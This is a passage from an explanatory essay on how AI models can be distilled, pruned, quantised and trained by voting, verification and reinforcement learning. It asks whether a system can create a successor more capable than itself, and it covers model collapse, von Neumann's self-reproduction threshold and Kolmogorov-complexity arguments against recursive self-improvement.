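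The team used a shorter, two-phase process for six smaller models. It trained each one first on text that larger Qwen3 models had generated, and then to match a larger model's probabilities on the small model's own attempts. This took about a tenth of the GPU-hours that the four-stage process would have taken for each small model, and the resulting models were more likely to solve a problem both on the first try and at least once in 64 tries. The comparison presumably leaves out the GPU-hours already used to train the larger models. Alibaba later used the same two phases for its vision models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

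The larger models learned much of their mathematical skill from rewards for answers that a program had checked. Distillation passed that skill on to the smaller models with a tenth of the compute.

### Pruning and quantisation

Compression starts from the trained weights. Pruning removes some of them, usually in whole blocks such as layers, neurons or attention heads, because removing scattered weights does little to make the model run more efficiently on hardware. Engineers run the model on a small sample of text, measure how much each block contributes to the output, and delete those that contribute least. They can remove layers, which makes the model shallower, or make every layer narrower.

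Pruning damages a model, and developers usually repair it by distillation, with the original model as the teacher. The student has a good start because it keeps the teacher's surviving weights. NVIDIA developed this recipe under the name Minitron. According to *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), its 8-billion-parameter Minitron model needed 40 times fewer training tokens than an earlier NVIDIA model of the same size that was trained from scratch. A follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), describes how the company trains only the largest model in a family from scratch and cuts it down to make the others.

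Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. For example, a model might have the four weights 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. Four bits can represent sixteen whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. If one unit stands for 0.1, the computer stores the weights as 7, 3, −1 and 0, and reads them back as 0.70, 0.30, −0.10 and 0. Their sum changes only from 0.93 to 0.90. Two bits can represent only four whole numbers, such as −2 to 1. One unit then has to stand for 0.7 to represent the largest weight, so the other three round to zero and the sum falls to 0.70.

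The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 gigabytes at 16 bits and 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. In practice the 4-bit version is slightly larger, because each block of weights also stores a scale factor. A common 4-bit format averages 4.5 bits per weight, or about 17 gigabytes for this model. The smaller file fits on cheaper hardware and often runs faster too, because reading weights from memory takes up much of the time needed to process each token.

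### One model, cut and then rounded

NVIDIA combined all of these methods in a model it released in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) explains how the company fitted a descendant of a 120-billion-parameter model into the 24 gigabytes it had budgeted on a laptop-class machine. Both the original model, called the parent, and the smaller one are mixtures of experts, meaning many of their layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

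The engineers first ran about 8 million tokens through the parent and ranked its experts and their internal channels by importance, so that the least useful would be cut first. During the first 8 billion tokens of distillation from the parent, a small additional network learned how many experts each layer should keep and how wide those experts should be, with a penalty if the total size differed from the target by more than 5%. Layers that had held 512 experts kept between 240 and 496, and the model used 9 experts per token instead of 22.

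With this design fixed, distillation continued to a total of 120 billion tokens. It took about 64 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 8,200 GPU-hours. The new model had 74 billion parameters, 38% fewer than its parent, and averaged 54.74 over nine benchmarks, about 5% below the parent's 57.58.

After further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, NVIDIA rounded the experts' weights to about 2 bits each and those of most other parts to 4.5 or 8.5. The file shrank from 148 gigabytes to 22.1. To limit the loss in quality, the engineers trained the rounded model on 26 billion tokens to match the probabilities of its unrounded version, using the Jaccard loss. They say the rounding loses information by design. In their experience, a large model at 2 bits is better than a model half its size at 4 bits, which takes up about the same memory.

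| Test | Parent, 120 billion parameters | Pruned and retrained, 74 billion | Same, at about 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Factual recall (AA-Omniscience accuracy) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 51.2 | 55.6 | 52.2 |

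The final model kept 95% of its parent's score on science questions but only 65% on factual recall. A plausible reason is that each fact has to be stored in the weights, while one method of reasoning can be used on thousands of questions. An average over benchmarks would hide this difference, which matters to customers who need the model to recall facts.

The final model scored below its parent on 13 of the 14 tests that NVIDIA reports. The exception is tool use, which improved because NVIDIA trained the pruned model by reinforcement learning on simulated tool-use tasks. This raised its score on that test from about 48 to 56, though rounding then removed some of the gain. The fine-tuning data also included text from other companies' models, such as Kimi K3, so the parent wasn't the only teacher. Neither the reinforcement learning nor the training on other models' text is compression.

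The 22-gigabyte model is weaker than the one it came from, but in NVIDIA's own testing it beat the 16-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on 11 of 14 tests. The Qwen model takes about 70 gigabytes, roughly three times as much memory.

*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes how the developers of a Polish-language model applied NVIDIA's earlier recipe to it. They pruned the model, kept the remaining weights and retrained it using only the forward KL divergence.

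### Lower cost and higher ability

Some methods make a model faster while leaving its answers essentially the same. NVIDIA's release came with a drafter, a small network that predicts the next seven tokens. The main model checks all seven at once, which takes little longer than producing a single token, and keeps the predictions that match what it would have generated. In tests, each check yielded between four and five tokens on average.

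Distillation and compression change a model's answers, usually for the worse, but the smaller model can still reasonably be counted as more capable if it is cheaper to run. For the same money, it can run for longer or in more copies, and may get more done. The difference in cost can be large even within one model family. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that one task in a standard set costs an average of $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.21 with GPT-5.6 Luna, so five attempts by Luna cost about as much as one by Sol.

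Suppose Sol fixes a certain kind of bug in 70% of attempts and Luna in 30%. If Luna makes five independent attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Luna is therefore the better choice if its five attempts cost the same as one of Sol's and unit tests can identify a successful fix. A smaller model can thus outperform a larger one on the same budget, even if the larger model helped to make it.

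This advantage depends on the task. Suppose Sol solves a hard research problem in 20% of attempts and Luna in 1%. For the price of one attempt by Sol, Luna can make five, with about a 5% chance that at least one succeeds. With five times as much money, Sol can make five attempts and has a 67% chance of solving the problem, while Luna can make 25 and has a 22% chance. Luna's real figures would probably be lower, because repeated attempts by one model tend to fail in the same way. And if no verifier exists, somebody has to work out which of the 25 answers is right.

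A smaller model's lower price makes it more capable across a broad range only if it leads on hard tasks as well as easy ones. If it does better than the larger model on a budget of one dollar per task but worse on a budget of a hundred, it is better value at the lower budget, but the larger model can still do things it can't.

The same distinction helps in reading figures about the falling price of AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

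Better methods of making small models can explain only part of this fall. *The Price of Progress (2025)*, which puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, attributes it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early drop would involve no technical change.

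The series tracks the price of reaching a fixed score, so a 13-fold fall means that something AI could already do has become cheaper, whatever the causes. The price could have fallen just as much if the best models had stopped improving, as long as other models kept catching up with them at lower prices.

The models that OpenAI released in November 2026 illustrate the difference. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that model at 57 points and $6.24 a task, so Sol cost roughly 94 cents a task. Sol made a score of 57 cheaper to reach without raising the highest score that anyone could reach.

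GPT-6.2 Astra came out with Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The release therefore brought both existing performance at a lower price and higher performance.

GPT-6.2 Sol might still be more capable than GPT-6 Astra on the same budget. One task with Astra costs as much as six or seven with Sol, so the same money could pay for Sol to work longer or make repeated attempts. Even if Sol then did better on a broad range of tasks, nobody could tell from scores and prices whether Astra had been used to make it.

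### What these methods require of a creator

To make a small model by distillation, an AI needs a teacher's probabilities or text, and it can write the text itself. Pruning and quantisation require the larger model's weights, so an agent that has only bought access to another company's model could distil it but not prune it.

The creator also needs a procedure, much of which is public. Researchers have published the loss functions and many of the training schedules, and NVIDIA's quantisation software is available online. The remaining work is mostly engineering: choosing a teacher the student can learn from, setting the temperature, finding a stable learning rate and repairing failed runs. This work can take skill. For example, NVIDIA found that training at 2 bits needed about twice the learning rate that worked best at 4 bits, and that the choice of training data mattered more.

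A creator can do all of this well without being able to answer any question better than the teacher. The teacher's outputs define success at every step, so the creator can measure progress by how closely the student matches them. If the student is supposed to answer questions the teacher gets wrong, that measure no longer works, and the creator needs another source of correct answers or a way to recognise them.

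## How a model can surpass the source of its training data

A student model that copies its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes. To do better than the teacher, the student needs information that the teacher's individual answers lack. It can get this from combining many answers, from knowledge it already has, or from a procedure that separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Averaging out errors

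Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one of them.

Majority voting improves accuracy only if the voters make different mistakes. If three voters are each right 70% of the time but always go wrong on the same questions, the majority is also right 70% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35.2% of the time, even when their errors are independent. When there are many possible answers, though, the most common answer can be correct even if most voters are wrong, as long as the wrong votes are scattered.

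A model trained on many people's choices learns roughly how often people make each choice. If 40% of chess players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among six poor moves, a well-trained model will give the best move a probability of 0.4 and each poor move 0.1. At temperature 1, the model samples from these probabilities and plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players it learned from. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the most probable move, which here is the best one.

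In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game, using only games between players below a certain rating. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

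At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the best players in their training data only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model sampling at temperature 1 can't outperform the best player, because its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best one.

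Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A plausible reason is that weak players blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. These players' moves varied less, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this, so a vote had fewer differences to average out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who makes errors. They add that a model's success at removing errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

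Voting can also combine different kinds of knowledge. Suppose one expert always finds the right move in openings but guesses among three moves in endgames, and another does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings, each expert is right two thirds of the time. A model trained on both experts' moves gives the right move a probability of two thirds in every position, so it is always right if it picks its most probable move. An AI successor could surpass several specialised models this way if it learned from all of them.

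Even a single model can improve by voting among its own answers. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpen Without Search* that a model can give the right answer more often than any one wrong answer and still usually be wrong. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the right answer's probability to 0.57. Using fourth powers instead raises it to 0.84. Researchers call this sharpening. It normally requires many scored attempts for each question, but Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained a model to give sharpened answers in a single attempt.

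A sharpened model beats its creator if each gets one attempt, but the creator could catch up by making more attempts and taking a vote among them. Sharpening also makes results worse when the most probable answer is wrong, since the model then gives that answer more often. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with rewards for correct answers on three small models. Sharpening alone brought limited gains in mathematics, while rewards made learning more stable and could improve results much more.

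### Ability the student already has

Poor training data can bring out ability that a student model already has. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, used weak models to supervise much stronger ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic has since had AI agents research the same problem.

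The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave them an estimate of the best it could do. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling score − supervisor's score)

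If the small supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 72%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's labels worked as well as correct ones.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. The researchers then added a term to the loss that favoured confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With this term, the largest student recovered nearly 80% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. Results on other tasks were worse. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. When the task was to predict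 which chatbot replies people prefer, students recovered only about 10%.

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would repeat every error and be no more accurate than the supervisor. But the students in these experiments trained on limited data, and larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors.

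The student, GPT-4, got its strength from OpenAI's earlier pretraining rather than from the supervisor, and the weak labels mostly served to indicate which task to perform. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. As with Luna, much of the result depended on a base model that people had already built.

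Students had matched or beaten their teachers before. Burns and colleagues cite a 2018 study of "born-again networks" by Furlanello and colleagues, in which the student was at least as capable as the teacher. That student began with random parameters, so it had no hidden ability, but it also had access to the correct labels.

Later research found limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the PGR in an image classification test fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses theoretical analysis to trace the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to training the student on its labels for too long. Weak supervision therefore works best when the supervisor is only slightly weaker than the student. Burns and colleagues tried to keep this gap small with a chain of models,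 each supervising one slightly larger than itself. The chain helped with chess puzzles, made little difference on language tasks and did not improve predictions of people's preferences.

### Searching, checking and retraining

A model can also improve by trying many possibilities, keeping the ones that work and training on them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, is the classic example. It started with random parameters and no human games. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who was likely to win. A search procedure used these estimates to explore thousands of possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen by itself.

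The program played both sides of each game, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next round of searching more effective, and the cycle repeated. The extra ability came from the computation used for search and from the rules of Go, so the program could keep improving without a stronger player to teach it.

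Language models can use a similar loop. In STaR, introduced by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and a program discards every attempt with a wrong final answer. The model then trains on the rest. If it solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, training on all of them would keep its success rate at 10%, but training on only the correct ones makes correct solutions more likely. The data-processing inequality, which limits what a system can gain by reworking its own data, does not rule out this improvement, because the check adds information from outside the model.

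Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses failed attempts, by making the model less likely to repeat them. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026). Neither reward depended on the model's reasoning.

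The loop works only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A program can likewise run a unit test without being able to write the code that passes it. If checking took as much skill as solving, developers would need a verifier as capable as the model they were trying to create.

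Verifiers also have to become more accurate as problems get harder. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, 79% of the accepted answers are right, so they are useful as training data. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 92% of the accepted answers are wrong. A verifier that works on today's problems may therefore fail on the harder ones that a more capable successor would have to learn from.

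Formal proofs and arithmetic have nearly perfect verifiers, but many tasks don't. *SARL* (2026) describes reliance on automatic checks as a bottleneck in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was right, and even then luck may have decided the outcome.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether these rewards teach language models to solve new problems or only make them more consistent on problems they could already solve sometimes. To distinguish between the two, they often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the standard estimate is:

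pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Researchers average pass@k over all problems in a test. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

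| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model was far more likely to be right on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than the base model. With many attempts, a similar base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses can inflate such figures, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved and found valid reasoning for most of them.

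Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the huge number of texts a language model could write. Random text almost never solves a problem, so the model has to start from what it learned in pretraining, and its attempts seldom go far beyond that. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve because the student learned new methods from the teacher.

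Many training recipes also include a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a strong penalty stops reinforcement learning from searching freely. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of every right answer by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. If β is 0.25, the multiplier is about 55. A right answer that starts at 1% can rise to about 36%, but one that starts at 0.0001% reaches only about 0.005%. The penalty can't explain everything, though, because Yue and colleagues left it out of the experiment in the table.

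*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argued that reinforcement learning does enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, if training goes on for long enough. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models with up to thousands of attempts per problem. Four of Wu's co-authors, including Liu, had also worked on ProRL. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On one hard graph-colouring task, the trained model was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the trained model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested.

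The broadest evidence from 2026 also suggests that most of the gain is in reliability. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the models they started from and divided each gain into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means that a model gives an answer before running out of tokens, and reliability means being correct when it does finish. Reach is the number of problems that the trained model solves but the starting model failed on all eight attempts, minus the number for which the reverse is true.

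When tokens were scarce, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of the gap when given more tokens. When tokens were plentiful, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five of these successes held up on closer examination. However, all 20 starting models had already learned through distillation to reason at length, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

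Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which every step replaces one string of letters with another. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". They knew all the rules, so they could check each step the model wrote. They then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens to fit within this limit.

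The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. A second model, trained only on its own successful attempts, as in STaR, improved faster at first but levelled off. A successful attempt can contain invalid steps, and this model learned those too. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failed attempts.

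The result was much the same for Qwen3-4B, a language model that had to simplify logic circuits. At the four levels where the step-by-step solution was too long, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the model it started from rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never required, applying it correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

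These shortcuts were new, but the problems were hard mainly because of the token limit. The starting version of Qwen3-4B solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, so it might have solved many of the others with a higher one. Yang would have counted part of this gain as finishing. It is still an improvement when both models have the same limit, and a model that can shorten a long argument may be able to use the tokens it saves to fit a longer one.

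The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning at various stages. When they applied it directly to the base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics problems. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning causes the narrowing. It can't be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in base models without fine-tuning. Yue's team also allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and a base model that is behind after 32 attempts may still catch up with the model trained by reinforcement learning.

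*KARL* (2026) reports gains at every number of attempts for agents that search for information. The trained model could solve some questions that the starting model had failed 16 times. However, these questions came from the training data, and 16 failures don't show that the starting model was unable to solve them.

Differences in the starting models' skills may explain much of the disagreement. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning taught models that already knew two functions, f and g, to compute f(g(x)), a combination missing from their earlier training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning helped a model solve chains of three to five subproblems only if it had already practised chains of two. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models could master two mathematical skills separately and still usually fail at problems that needed both.

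*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) explains these results by measuring whether the starting model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one. If it can do both, reinforcement learning makes success more reliable. If it can carry out the steps but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, as long as some attempts succeed. If it can't carry out the steps, it needs other training first.

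If a solution has five steps and the model chooses the right next step one time in ten, it will produce the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts. A training run that makes 16 attempts per problem will almost never see a success, even if the model can carry out every step when told to. Qu found that some small models could perform every step but learned nothing until they had seen a few examples of complete solutions. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final answers earn rewards, any method may in the worst case need exponentially many checks to improve much on the base model.

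A few examples from a teacher can help reinforcement learning extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, began by identifying problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher had to be able to solve those problems, and an AI trying to create a successor more capable than itself may have no such teacher.

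When allowed only one attempt per problem, a model that is right 42.5% of the time is more capable than one that is right 9.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore help produce a more capable successor even if it only improves reliability. The dispute over whether it does more than that matters more for a long series of successors. If training only turned occasional successes into reliable ones, a model that could solve 67% of problems in 256 attempts might approach 67% on its first attempt, and further rounds would then add little. To keep improving, each model would have to solve some problems that its predecessor could not. The evidence shows that this can happen, but mostly on a small scale and in models far smaller than frontier models.

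### When recycled data makes models worse

Repeated training on a model's own output can also destroy ability. In the usual sequence, which *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes, developers train a model on real data, use it to generate a dataset, train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this leads to model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished an early stage, in which rare events disappear, from a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

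Chance alone can start the process. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences mentions a rare disease, and each model writes 1,000 sentences to train the next. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, the first has a 37% chance of never mentioning the disease, in which case the second cannot learn about it. After five generations, the chance that mentions of the disease have disappeared is about 73%.

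*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error, which are limited samples, a model's limited ability to represent the data, and imperfect training. Errors carry over from each generation to the next. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

Developers nevertheless routinely train on synthetic text, as the Qwen team did with its smaller models. That text came from stronger models, and the team did not recycle it from generation to generation. Keeping real data in the training set also helps. If each generation in the example adds its 1,000 sentences to the original ones, the sentence about the disease is never lost, although the original text makes up only a sixth of the total after five generations. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026)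 reports that adding synthetic data to existing data can have sharply different results from replacing the existing data, but that even adding it prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

Checking the synthetic data is another defence. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written examples. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) found that real data had a stabilising effect, and describes earlier work using a verifier to admit only high-quality samples.

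A verifier can remove false statements about the rare disease, but it can't restore true ones that the model no longer writes, and it can even speed up their loss. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines organisations that check synthetic data against their own limited records. For example, a hospital that keeps only the synthetic patients who resemble its own will discard realistic cases of kinds it has never treated. Reinforcement learning can similarly narrow the range of a model's outputs even when the verifier is accurate, as in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

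## Whether a system can build something more capable than itself

Model collapse is a practical problem, and developers can work around it with fresh data and good checks. Some writers make the stronger claim that no machine can ever build one more capable than itself. Several of their arguments use real theorems but also depend on assumptions about ability that the theorems don't prove.

### Von Neumann's threshold

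The mathematician John von Neumann discussed the question in lectures he gave in 1949, which appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The automata in the title are imaginary machines that pick up simple parts and join them into other machines. Experience with factories suggests that such machines can only make things simpler than themselves:

1. To build a product, a machine must contain a complete description of it, along with rules for putting it together.
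2. Anything that contains all this is more complicated than the product.
3. So a machine can build only things simpler than itself.

Living things suggest the opposite, because today's organisms descend from much simpler ones. Von Neumann remarked that each conclusion seems obvious on its own. He reconciled them by proposing that "there exists a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, he thought, synthesis "can become explosive", with each automaton making others more complex than itself. By complexity he meant "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to capability than to intricate structure.

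He supported this with a design for a machine that copies itself. A constructor reads a description on a tape and builds whatever it describes. A copier duplicates tapes. A controller runs the constructor and copier in the right order and attaches a copied tape to the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, the machine builds a copy of itself, including the tape. Because the copier duplicates the tape, the tape doesn't need to describe itself, which would require a description inside the description and so on without end.

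Premise 2 therefore fails, because this machine contains everything needed to build its offspring and is no more complicated than they are. The tape can also describe an extra device that the parent lacks. The offspring then has more parts than its parent, which makes it more complex by the crudest standard von Neumann considered. But the growth stops after one generation, because the offspring's tape describes only what the offspring already has. Somebody also had to design the extra device. The machine's only source of novelty is mutation, a random change to the tape. Most mutations are lethal, but one that alters only the extra device can pass to later generations.

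Von Neumann left much unproved. He had no way to measure complexity. He guessed that the threshold lay at millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate. In a manuscript from 1952 and 1953, he concluded that automata can build other automata and reproduce themselves. He was more cautious about whether they can progress to more complicated and efficient types, because nobody had defined "efficiency" precisely enough. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved that a threshold exists for a formally defined quantity called generation rank, but this result has little bearing on skill at mathematics or programming.

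Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may face a similar threshold. They hypothesize that a model can keep improving itself only if it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself, and they judge that current models can't. This may well limit a model that rewrites its own weights. A creator that trains a separate successor needs a much less complete description of itself, because a training program and a dataset can produce billions of weights that nobody could have written down beforehand. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a similar answer to a critic who held that designing a system smarter than people requires complete self-knowledge. He points out that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one.

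### The information argument

A second objection concerns information. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference computer. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a very low K, because a one-line program can print it. A million coin tosses almost always have a K close to a million, because no description of them is much shorter than the full list. Eliezer Yudkowsky warns in *Complexity and Intelligence* that this differs from the everyday sense of "complexity", which brings to mind a huge machine full of gears.

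The argument runs as follows:

1. The creator is a closed, deterministic program, which receives nothing from outside after it starts and makes no random choices.
2. Such a program can't produce anything whose K is much higher than its own.
3. A much more capable system must have a much higher K.
4. So the creator can't produce a much more capable system.

Premise 2 is a theorem with a short proof. Suppose program A runs for t steps and leaves program B in its memory. Anyone can then describe B with the instruction "run A for t steps and print the result". This description contains A, the number t and a fixed amount of text, so:

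K(B) ≤ K(A) + K(t) + c

The constant c is the length of the fixed text and doesn't depend on A or B. The running time adds little. Even if A runs for 10³⁰ steps, writing that number in binary takes only about 100 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends.

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 post to a mailing list about advanced AI, Matt Mahoney included a version of this theorem among the arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mahoney later applied it to a series of programs, each of which writes the next. Yampolskiy reports in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that Mahoney proved the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because the first program and the number n are enough to reconstruct it. A million generations would add only about 20 bits, apart from a fixed overhead. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a series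 could gain very little knowledge.

Premise 3 is false, because capability also depends on how much work a system has to do to get an answer. Suppose an 8,000-bit program contains the rules of a board game with 10 billion possible positions. In a day, it works backwards from the finished games and stores the best move for every position. The new player consists of this table and a few lines of code that look up moves. It fills several gigabytes, but its K is only slightly above 8,000, since the short program can generate the table. If each player has a tenth of a second per move, the new one plays perfectly, while the original has to search and often runs out of time.

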